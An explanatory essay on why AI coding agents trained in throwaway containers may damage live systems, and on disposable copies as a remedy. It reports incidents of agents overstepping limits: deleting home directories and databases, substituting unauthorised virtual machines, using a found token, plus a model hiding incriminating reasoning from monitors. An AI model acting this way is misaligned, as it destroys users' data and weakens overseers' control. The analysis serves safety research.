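# Keeping AI agents from damaging real systems: disposable copies or training on shared state

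## Why training in throwaway containers can teach careless habits

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database client or a web browser. Companies use agents to fix software, tidy file systems and update customer records, often on machines that many people depend on. Agents learn much of this skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

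Coding agents usually practise in a training container, an isolated computer environment (sometimes a small virtual machine) that the trainer creates for one attempt and deletes afterwards. Wiping the wrong directory there does no harm, but the same command on a company's server could destroy a year of someone's work. Engineers can either give the deployed agent disposable copies to work on or change the training so that the agent practises on state that lasts or belongs to somebody else.

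### One attempt from start to finish

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, divide the training set-up into an environment and a task. The environment is the actions open to the model and the files and programs those actions affect. The task is a written instruction plus a grader, the program or model that scores the result. Their simplest example is a repository (a project's code and its history) with a bug and some failing tests. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to the grade.

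*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs these rollouts. The trainer starts a container from a stored image, which holds a fixed version of the repository and the software it needs. The agent reads the bug report, then runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the trainer extracts a patch, which lists the differences between the agent's code and the version it started from. The trainer applies the patch in a separate grading container, made from the same image, and runs the tests there. The test results become the reward for the learning algorithm, and the trainer releases both containers.

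*SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for coding agents, uses a coarse reward of 1 if the patch passes every specified test and 0 otherwise. Some of those tests already passed before the agent changed anything, so an agent that breaks a feature they cover scores 0. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single pass-or-fail reward and explains how it changes the model. The trainer runs a group of rollouts on the same task and gives each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

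The Amazon procedure transfers only the patch to the grading container. Any other effects of the agent's work, such as killed processes, changed settings or deleted files that were never under version control, disappear with the first container. The tests run on a machine where those processes, settings and files are intact. Du and colleagues instead test the final state of the container the agent worked in, so losing a file would deprive the agent of its reward only if the tests needed that file.

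### Why trainers use containers at all

Half-trained models run odd commands whose effects must be contained. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes running each training task in its own small virtual machine because the code is untrusted and tasks can change the state of the environment. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports damage from ordinary mistakes under weaker isolation. One agent ran a text search over the entire file system, reached a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers on the same machine share that kernel, so a crash can take down other tasks too. Another agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same word forever, and the logs grew by tens of gigabytes.

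Comparing rewards within a group makes sense only if every rollout started from the same state, and *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists controlled, resettable task states as the purpose of its sandboxes. Small differences can spoil the comparison. Yan and colleagues graded 500 known-correct patches under varying conditions, and 15 passed under some conditions but failed under others. Of those 15, 11 failed when the grading container had no outbound network access.

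Training also uses too many containers for anyone to clean up individually. Amazon's service created 3.1 million containers for 122 training runs in two weeks, with a peak of 11,858 at once. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, about 160 machines, serves roughly 3 million a day and has held around 380,000 at the same time. The easiest way to clean up is to delete each container entirely, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls these containers "disposable task environments".

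### What real systems have that a container lacks

Real systems differ from a training container in three ways: their state persists from one task to the next, other people or agents use that state, and some losses are permanent. A company's main customer database usually has all three properties, so they are easy to confuse, but a setting can have any one of them largely without the others.

Persistence can cause problems even when the state is private and recoverable. For example, an agent might keep notes between tasks in a folder that nobody else reads. A wrong note will still mislead the agent next week, even if the owner backs up the folder every night and can restore any earlier version.

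OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a coding model, describes training on shared state that did not persist. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent was working, so the agent had to deal with changes that were not its own, but no real person could lose anything.

Irreversible actions that leave shared state unchanged are harder to find. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider agents that phone banks and support lines for customers, and note that a real phone call can't be replayed. Suppose the agent rings a business once, at the wrong hour. It can't take the call back, even though the call leaves no file for the next task and nothing for a colleague to edit. The call may still leave some shared trace, since whoever answered may remember it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if compensation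 costs too much, and gives the examples of a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup. The deletion example shows that permanence depends on the surroundings as much as on the command, since someone with a backup could restore the same data in ten minutes.

Training in containers does teach an agent something about consequences. Files and running programs carry over from one command to the next within a rollout, so an agent that deletes something it needs later will do worse on the task. But it doesn't learn from consequences that would appear only after the rollout is graded.

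### The gap as a formula

Write r for the task reward and h for harm to anything the grader did not check, measured in the same units. E[·] stands for the average over tasks and over the random choices the agent makes. Training maximises

E[r]

while the people who deploy the agent want as much as possible of

E[r] − E[h].

The gap is E[h], the expected harm. Inside a container, h is close to zero because there is nothing of value to lose, so in a narrow sense the training reward is correct. The same habits become a problem when the agent runs somewhere h is not zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, warns that an objective covering one aspect of an environment may give no weight to the others. Better optimisation does not fix this. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) identifies a class of side effects that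 come from the reward itself, defined as those that would remain even if training found the best possible policy for that reward.

Training can also push an agent towards carelessness, rather than just being indifferent to it. In an invented example, an agent is fixing a bug, and the container's disk fills up while it compiles the code to check its fix. The project has a folder `build`, full of compiler output that anyone can regenerate, and a folder `data`, which the tests never open. In a careless rollout, the agent runs `rm -rf build data`, which deletes both folders without a confirmation prompt, and carries on. In a careful rollout, it deletes only `build`, finds that it still needs a little more space, and looks for something else that is safe to remove. Sometimes it finds something, and sometimes it runs out of turns.

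Suppose the group has four rollouts. The two careless ones pass, and of the two careful ones, one passes and one fails. The mean reward is 0.75 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −1.5. The careless rollouts average +0.5 and the careful ones −0.5, so the update reinforces deleting `data`, though nobody intended to reward that. If all four had passed, every advantage would have been zero and the agent would have learned nothing about `data` from the group. The effect therefore comes from tasks where being careful makes success less likely, and its strength depends on how many training tasks are like that. Developers sometimes also subtract a little reward for extra tool calls to keep the agent quick, which discourages checking who owns a folder because the check takes a tool call.

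If the agent runs the same command on a shared machine, where `data` is the only copy of a colleague's dataset, it deletes that dataset. The command still frees the same disk space, the tests still pass, and r is still 1.

There is evidence that agents can complete a task and still make changes the user didn't authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change the agent made with a list of what the user had authorised. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change. Many of these involved ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%, which is probably a fairer estimate. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and the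 study did not measure how serious the consequences of the unauthorised changes would have been.

Li and Shi trained a small model on shell tasks in containers, once with a reward for the outcome only and once with an added penalty for each destructive command. The outcome-only model averaged 3.71 violations per attempt, and the penalised model averaged 0.66. Both solved about a tenth of the tasks, so this is a weak agent, and comparing two trained models doesn't show how many of the 3.71 violations were there before training. The results do show that an outcome reward can leave much destructive behaviour in place that a different reward removes. They don't show whether such habits caused the deletions that users have reported from deployed agents, such as the deleted home directories that Willison (2026) mentions in connection with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

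### Two places to intervene

One remedy makes h small at deployment without changing the agent's habits. The agent works on a disposable copy of the live state, meaning the files, databases and services that people are using. A person or a program later applies the agent's changes to the original, a step called promotion. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes an early example, the coding agent Codex, which worked in a temporary container that held the user's code and had no internet access. The user reviewed the changes before accepting them. OpenAI's reason was that a mistake could destroy data if the agent worked on a user's own computer or had a connection to a remote database. Four months later, the successor model was also available in users' own terminals, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025). In the invented case, `rm -rf build data`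 would empty two folders in the copy, and the colleague's dataset would survive unless promotion applied the deletion to the original.

The other remedy changes the agent's habits by training it on state that persists or belongs to others. The reward becomes r − λh, where λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of harm. This form is older than language-model agents. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) explains that the penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking straight through a vase, but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette. In the four rollouts above, if the lost dataset counts as h = 1, the two habits earn the same average reward at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the careless rollouts score 0, and the averages swap to −0.5 for careless and +0.5 for careful.

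To do this the trainer needs a way to measure h, and once the grader measures a harm, h includes only the harms the grader still leaves out. OpenAI used a narrow measure when it rewarded the model for not reverting the simulated user's edits. *StateForge* (2026) describes a broader one, in which the trainer compares the whole recorded state before and after the rollout and gives the full state-change reward only if the requested changes are there and no others remain. The trainer then doesn't have to list possible damage in advance, which matters because, as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes, graders often cannot anticipate side effects before an agent has attempted the task. It also means that the agent loses no reward for damage it repairs before the rollout ends.

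## Finding out whether a training habit caused the damage

Retraining an agent to be careful makes most sense if it damages live systems because of careless habits it learned in the container. If the damage has another cause, a disposable copy would still limit the loss, but a new reward might address the wrong problem. Companies and users have described a number of incidents since late 2025, and their accounts give some idea of the causes, though none of the incidents was a controlled experiment.

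At least four other explanations could account for the damage. The agent may have made a simple mistake, such as using the wrong path. It may have been too persistent, forcing its way past an obstacle when it should have stopped. It may have read the user's permission too broadly. Or its access may have been too wide, so an ordinary error damaged something valuable.

These explanations overlap with the container explanation more than they compete with it. Wide access explains why an error caused a loss, but not why the agent made the error. Mistakes, persistence and broad readings of permission describe what the agent did, and the container explanation proposes where that tendency came from. For example, an agent might fail to check a path because using a wrong path had no consequences in training, in which case "mistake" and "training habit" would both be correct. Investigators need to establish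 in each case whether the container explanation accounts for anything that ordinary error would not.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* came out on 9 July 2026. Within a week, users of the company's coding agent Codex reported that the new model had deleted their files. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish said that Sol, the flagship version, finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. A subagent (a second agent that the first one starts for part of the work) received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home directory, but Kudish had backups.

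The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a review subagent reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong during a cleanup and ran `rm -rf` on the real directory. Shumer stopped it partway. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost data from a live production database. His screenshot shows the model's explanation that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables.

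Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation in a post that Willison quotes. OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" of deletions. In the most common case it found, the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without a sandbox (which limits the files that commands can touch) or auto-review (which checks risky actions and rejects some of them). The model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary directory, but made "an honest mistake" and deleted the real `$HOME`.

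On a Mac or Linux machine, `$HOME` holds the path of the user's home directory, and many programs use it to decide where to keep their settings. People often point it to a temporary folder so that a test run doesn't touch the user's real settings, so the first step was arguably a precaution. But suppose the agent sets `HOME=/tmp/test` in one shell and later runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in another to clean up. The second shell still has the original value, so the command deletes the real home directory. This is only one way the error could arise, but it shows how an agent following a sensible plan could delete the user's files without any disregard for them.

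Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI's Sottiaux considered the behaviour undesirable even when a user had deliberately switched the protections off. OpenAI has written that some users move to full access because frequent approval requests frustrate them and make long background sessions impossible. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an earlier case involving GPT-5.4. The user granted full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, and about 240 GB of data then disappeared from one drive.

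Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem and said that such incidents happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). The fixes followed in August, and the accounts cited here are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on the news site The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI closed off a way users could end up in full access unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stricter automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and extra reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour.

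The extra training isn't evidence that earlier training caused the problem, because reinforcement learning could reduce a bad behaviour that came from anywhere, including the human-written text the model first learned from. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so a fall in deletions wouldn't show which change worked.

The container explanation only partly fits the home-directory cases. In the Amazon training procedure, only the patch leaves the container, so an agent that wiped the home directory as its last act would lose no reward. That could explain why the model never learned to check the path, but not why it was cleaning up at all. Tidying a container that is about to be deleted earns nothing when the reward depends only on tests, and a penalty for each tool call would discourage it. The habit probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from examples of good practice in human-written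 code or from a grader that withholds reward for leftover changes, as StateForge's does.

The damage to Lemos's database is more consistent with a training habit. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and many test suites empty the database first so that every run starts clean. In a typical training container, the agent can reach only a throwaway database, so it can safely run the suite without checking which database it is connected to. The same command erases real data if the agent is connected to the production database. However, human developers also run tests against the wrong database, without ever having trained in containers.

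Similar accidents have happened with other agents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision" and names the model as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns links that make one folder lead to another. Variables and links are easy to get wrong, so I would expect ordinary mistakes to cause the same accidents whether or not the companies share a training practice that makes agents careless with paths.

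### The wrong virtual machines

The plain-mistake explanation works less well for a case from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the company's system card. A user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed active processes on them and force-removed worktrees, working folders attached to a code repository. Later it acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

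The model failed to find the machines it had permission to delete and substituted others. It hadn't misread a 1 as a 5. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes, which would have protected the work, but the force option turns off that check.

OpenAI attributes misbehaviour of this kind in coding work to overeagerness to complete the task and to reading instructions too permissively, assuming that actions are allowed unless the user has "explicitly and unambiguously" prohibited them. Both causes fit the case of the virtual machines well. OpenAI also suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves more than its predecessor partly because it is more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) emphasises persistence.

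OpenAI doesn't draw the link to training containers, but it is a reasonable inference. Everything an agent finds in a container usually belongs to its task, and the agent can't kill another user's process if there are no other users. A grader that rewarded only completion would also favour an agent that finds some substitute over one that stops to ask, but it would do so on a permanent machine as well as in a disposable container.

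### Kiro, PocketOS and Anthropic's log

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a customer-facing service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

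Amazon's reply explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so instead of making a smaller repair. Nothing in the reply links that choice to training. Rebuilding from scratch takes little effort in a container, so it could have become a habit there. But engineers also routinely rebuild broken environments, and Kiro could have picked up the idea from their writing.

Wide access mattered just as much at PocketOS. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) follows a post-mortem by NeuralTrust. The agent hit a credential error in staging, a rehearsal version of the live system. It searched the code for a way around the error and found a token for the hosting service Railway. Someone had created the token for managing domains, but it carried unrestricted authority. The agent wrongly assumed that its deletion would affect only staging. Railway's chief executive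 restored the data from internal backups that the company doesn't advertise as part of its standard service.

All four rival explanations apply here. The agent persisted after the credential error, treated a token it had found as one it could use, misjudged what the command would affect, and had far too much access. Removing any one of these might have saved the database, so it is hard to name a single cause.

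Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. In one, the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote Git branches. In others, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. Anthropic attributes all of them to the model being "overeager", meaning that it took initiative the user didn't intend.

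Another example, adapted from the same log, resembles the case involving OpenAI's virtual machines. A user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent listed the jobs on the cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic treats honest mistakes as a separate category, and its examples are an agent wrongly thinking that a shared resource is only for testing or that a branch is its own. This is probably the closest either developer comes to the container explanation. Both beliefs are nearly always true inside a container, so an agent could do well in training by assuming them. But Anthropic doesn't make that connection, and the same beliefs could come from misleading names or missing information.

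Some evidence suggests that permission is hard to judge even without pressure to finish a task. Anthropic built a classifier, running on its model Sonnet 4.6, that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to block an action. It failed to block 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The classifier had no task of its own to finish, so eagerness to finish one can't fully explain these errors. However, it may share some training history with the agent, and 52 cases is a small sample.

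### Tests that would separate the explanations

One useful test is to run the same task with and without signs that some files belong to another person. For the hypothetical agent whose disk fills up while it fixes a bug, the first version doesn't show who owns the folder `data`. In the second, the listing that the agent reads shows a colleague's name and an edit from ten minutes ago. The third adds an explicit instruction to leave `data` alone.

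An agent that respects ownership should delete `data` less often in the second version. If only the explicit ban helps, the agent is probably reading permission too broadly. If even the ban doesn't help, the tester should look for a plain mistake, such as a variable that expands to the wrong path, and see whether the deletions stop when the command is simpler. These results don't show where the tendency came from, but they narrow down what a training explanation would have to account for.

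OpenAI runs an evaluation close to the second version. It inserts user changes into the agent's workspace and checks whether the agent completes a difficult task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI had previously relied on extra cautionary prompts and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, so the difference in avoidance scores may not be due to training alone. OpenAI had also observed that Codex models became more destructive when they encountered users' edits. To isolate the effect of ownership, the evaluation would need a matched set of tasks in which the agent had made the same changes itself.

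The agent's written reasoning can help show whether it caused the damage by mistake or deliberately. If the agent wrote down a plan to revert a user's change, the reversion was deliberate and not the result of a mistyped path. In a related test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions and reversions of existing work more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did. This evidence may get weaker with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the successor, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

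In another test, the tester gives the agent the same files and request twice, once in a training-style container and once on what looks like an employee's workstation. The workstation can be a clone, so no real data is lost. The tester should count the destructive commands the agent attempts as well as actual losses, because a sandbox that blocks `rm -rf` prevents the loss even when the agent tries to delete the files.

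If the agent is equally destructive in both places, that fits the container explanation, but a simple mistake with a variable would look the same. Tasks where the right action differs between the two places would be more informative. For instance, deleting a scratch database is fine in the container, but on the workstation the connection settings point to a database that colleagues use. An agent that checks the settings and still deletes the shared database has a problem that better path handling won't fix. The comparison fails if the agent mistakes the workstation for a simulation.

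A developer can test whether training produced the behaviour by running the same tasks on saved versions of one model from before, during and after reinforcement learning. Raw counts of deletions would mislead, because a more capable agent gets further in the task and so faces the decision more often. Suppose an early version reaches the full disk in 20 of 100 attempts and deletes `data` in 5 of them, while a later version reaches it in 80 and deletes `data` in 20. Deletions have quadrupled, but both versions delete `data` in a quarter of the attempts that reach the full disk. Starting every version from the same point, just before the decision, makes them all face it equally often.

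OpenAI did this with two released models rather than successive stages of one. It took partial records of internal coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same points, and used a monitor to grade the results for severity. A simulator supplied the responses to the agent's tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and its examples include deleting cloud data without approval. Absolute rates remained low, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size.

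Both models started from the same situations, so harder tasks or less careful users can't explain the difference between them. That makes this much better evidence than a collection of user complaints. It doesn't show which part of training caused the difference, since OpenAI changed more than one thing between the two models. The simulation was also imperfect. When a model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

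Astra's improvement can't be traced to a single change either. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits alignment changes that range from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The grading change is the one that follows from the container explanation, but the published comparison doesn't separate its effect from the others. Complaints have also continued. In November 2026, one user, lasertiger, blamed another model in the family, GPT-6 Sol, for damage costing more than $10,000 in an unverified report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*.

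A developer could test the container explanation directly by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks and penalizing only one of them for destroying files. Li and Shi's shell experiment was similar, but it used a weak agent and ran only in containers. The developer could repeat it with a strong coding model, then test both copies on cloned workstations with tasks that neither had seen. To see what difference persistence makes, the developer could train a third copy without the penalty on machines that it has to keep using, where a deleted file makes its next task harder.

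## Giving a deployed agent a disposable copy

A disposable copy limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause. An agent can delete the same files because of a wrong path, an overeager cleanup or a careless habit learned in training. If those files are copies, the owner can throw them away and start again. This protects only what someone has copied, so a lot of the work must be done before the agent starts.

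### The procedure

Suppose a small online shop wants an agent to change how its software stores customers' addresses. The operator (whoever sets up the agent) would follow six steps.

1. List everything the task can touch. The code and the customer database come first, but the software may also write to a folder of uploaded images, send mail and charge cards. Its configuration files name most of these connections.
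2. Choose a copy for each part. The code can go in a worktree, the database in a branch and the images in a snapshot. Nobody can copy the mail service or the card processor, so the operator puts a stand-in in their place.
3. Remove the credentials that reach live systems. The agent gets a password for the copied database and none for the real one. The operator also has to look for passwords and access tokens in places the task doesn't use, such as old scripts and the home directory.
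4. Run the agent. It can delete and rebuild things in the copy without asking, which saves the user from approving each command.
5. Inspect the difference between the copy and the original. For code this is a patch. For the database it is a list of changed tables and columns with row counts, and for the images a list of files added, changed and deleted.
6. Promote or discard. A person or a separate program applies the accepted changes to the live state. If the inspection fails, the operator deletes the copy, using a credential that the agent never had.

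The first and third steps are the easiest to get wrong, because overlooking something produces no error message. For example, an agent mistakenly left with a live password works normally until it uses the password.

### Copying code and files

Git, the standard version-control program, keeps every committed version of a project in one store, along with branches and other names that point to particular versions. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to that store. According to Git's documentation, it shares everything with the original repository except a few files, such as `HEAD` (what the folder has checked out) and the index (changes ready for the next commit). An agent can therefore damage every source file in its worktree without touching the user's folder.

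Worktrees share more than many users probably expect. According to an older version of Git's documentation, they share nearly all names that begin with `refs/`, including the branches and the stash, where users set unfinished changes aside. If an agent runs `git stash clear` in its own worktree, it also deletes the user's stashed changes.

Worktrees also separate only the code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that agents in separate worktrees still share network ports, databases and external services unless someone separates those too. If an agent runs a destructive test suite in a worktree, it will empty whichever database the settings name. Worktrees can also share permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, if a user tells the agent to stop asking about a command in one worktree,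 the approval usually applies in every worktree of that repository. The user may have given that approval only because the files were copies.

A new worktree contains only the files under version control, so if the project needs an untracked folder such as `data`, the user has to copy it or link to it. If the user links to it, running `rm -rf data/*` in the worktree deletes the original files.

Even so, worktrees keep agents apart better than instructions do. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents in separate worktrees with teams that shared one folder and were told to stay out of each other's files. On a benchmark of rebuilding software libraries, the worktree teams scored 59.1% and the shared-folder teams 56.1%. On a benchmark of reproducing research papers, the scores were 63.3% and 55.5%, and the shared-folder teams did worse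 than a single agent. The scores rate finished work, so they measure interference, not lost data.

A file-system snapshot includes untracked files, installed packages and build output, which a worktree leaves out. It relies on copy-on-write, so the snapshot and the original share every disk block at first. When a program changes a block in one of them, the file system stores the new version separately, and the other keeps the old one. A snapshot is therefore fast to create and takes up space only as the two diverge.

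Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that the Btrfs and ZFS file systems can make nested copies but have no built-in command for applying a copy's changes to its parent. Their system, BranchFS, adds one. It copies a file into the agent's branch the first time the agent changes it, and records a deletion with a marker called a tombstone. In early tests, creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds regardless of the original's size, and committing a small change to the parent took under a millisecond. However, BranchFS copies whole files, so changing one byte of a 50 GB file would mean copying all 50 GB.

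File-system copies leave out running programs. If the operator restores the files while a program is still running, the program may hold in memory the contents of files that no longer exist. A virtual-machine snapshot can save the memory too, so a clone resumes with its programs open, but the disk and memory have to come from the same moment. The clone also has its own kernel, so a crash doesn't spread outside it.

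Cloning a whole machine also copies any access tokens in its files and any logged-in sessions in its memory. A clone of an employee's workstation can therefore reach whatever the employee can reach, unless the operator removes those credentials or blocks the network.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, timed two virtual-machine systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, on a coding workload. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a machine and 0.42 seconds to restore it. Saving everything is wasteful because an average step of the agent's work changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their own system stores only the changes and restores a state in 1.86 milliseconds. The table combines their figures with those for BranchFS and for Neon, a hosted database service.

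| Copy | What it isolates | What stays shared | Time to create | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Checked-out files and the index | Branches, stash, databases, ports | 0.1–1 s | Another set of checked-out files |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | All files in the snapshot | Running programs, network services | 10–100 ms | Changed blocks |
| BranchFS branch | All files in the workspace | Network services | Under 0.35 ms | A full copy of each changed file |
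| Neon database branch | Tables, their structure and the server that runs queries | Services outside the database, the owner's account | Seconds | Changed pages |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshot | Memory and running programs, plus files if the disk is copied too | Network services | 0.2–2 s | Roughly the size of the machine |

### Copying a database

Neon hosts Postgres, a widely used database that stores data in small, fixed-size blocks called pages. Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?* explains that its branches also use copy-on-write, so a branch reads its parent's pages and Neon saves a separate version of a page only when the branch changes it. Creating a branch takes seconds at any database size and uses no extra storage. Each branch has its own server process and connection string (the address and password that a program uses to connect),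 so the operator can give the agent access to only the branch. Databricks, which sells this kind of branching as Lakebase, says that creating a branch doesn't slow the production database.

Other designs have different trade-offs. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on the kind of work agents do. Neon took 25 times as long as a rival, Dolt, to create a branch, mainly because it starts a server for each one. Dolt shares one server among its branches, and its reads were between 5 and 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's service allowed only 20 live branches at once, and it finished 25 of the 100 steps in the software-development test. Few of these limits would affect one agent working on one migration, but a team of 50 agents would run into them quickly.

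Services use the word "copy" for quite different things. Neon's comparison of providers is specific, though Neon is itself a vendor. It says Amazon's Aurora allows 15 copy-on-write clones of a database, after which any further clones are full copies. Amazon's RDS restores a backup to a new server and charges for its full storage. Supabase's preview branches start with the database's structure and sample data, so they don't expose customers' details, but a migration that passes there can still fail on an unusual row in production.

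A branch of production contains real people's data. If the shop's software connects to the branch and still has the real mail password, a test of the "order shipped" message can reach customers. The tables may also hold access tokens for other services. Neon can create a branch that copies the table structure but no rows, which avoids both problems if the task doesn't need real data.

### A migration that goes wrong

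In this example, a 500 GB Postgres database on Neon has a 20 GB `customers` table with two address columns, `address` for deliveries and `billing_address` for invoices. An agent has to split `address` into street, city and postcode, then drop the old column. The sizes and times are invented, but the database behaves as Postgres does.

The operator creates a branch in five seconds. The agent adds the three new columns and fills them in for every customer, which takes 25 minutes. When a row changes, Postgres writes a new version and marks the old one as out of date, so the update alters nearly all of the 20 GB of existing pages and adds about 20 GB more. Ignoring indexes, the branch now stores roughly 40 GB of its own, or 8% of the database.

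Then the agent drops `billing_address` instead of `address`. The command finishes almost at once and writes very little, because Postgres only marks the column as dropped. A monitor that flags unusually heavy writes would flag the harmless update and miss the harmful drop.

The operator's check compares the columns with the ones the task should leave. `address` should be gone, but `billing_address` is missing instead. The check and the application's tests take four minutes together. The operator deletes the branch, having lost 29 minutes and used 40 GB of extra storage for less than half an hour. The shop took orders throughout and lost no customer addresses.

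A full copy would have needed 500 GB. Creating it at 200 MB per second would have delayed the agent's first command by about 42 minutes.

The operator could have lost even less time by taking a second branch after the 25-minute update. If the agent then drops the wrong column, the operator discards only the second branch and makes another from the first. The operator loses about four minutes, nearly all of it spent checking. Ang and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which an agent adds a column on one branch, fills it in on a child of that branch, and returns to the parent when the values turn out to be badly chosen.

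Ang and colleagues' measurements suggest that filling in columns accounts for most of the extra storage. After the software-development test, which changed table structures and filled in data, Neon reported 4.0 GB of extra storage and Dolt 93.1 MB. They trust these figures only to an order of magnitude, because the two systems completed different numbers of steps and Neon's reporting was delayed. They also found that Neon frees the space of a deleted branch, while Dolt keeps its history.

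### Why copy instead of undoing?

An operator could also let the agent work on the live database and reverse any mistakes. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach in *GoEX*, where they argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code before it runs. Checking afterwards is acceptable only if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is small, so they designed a program that runs an agent's commands with both protections.

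For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In "reversal", the language model writes a second command that is supposed to cancel the first. In "versioning", the database holds the changes in an open transaction until the user accepts them or rolls them back. Reversal lets other users keep working, but it depends on the model getting the second command right. Versioning guarantees that the old state can be restored, but it is slower.

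Reversal can fail for the dropped column because the obvious opposite of `DROP COLUMN billing_address` is `ADD COLUMN billing_address`, which brings back an empty column. GoEX tests its reversals in a container, but on a cut-down database that the model writes. If that database has the right columns but no addresses, a reversal that loses the addresses will still pass the test.

Recording each change before it happens helps undo an agent's work, provided the record covers every change. OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), saves a file's contents before its own editing tool changes them. That record misses changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also keeps a hidden Git repository for restoring earlier states. Discarding a disposable copy removes the agent's changes without anyone needing to know what they were.

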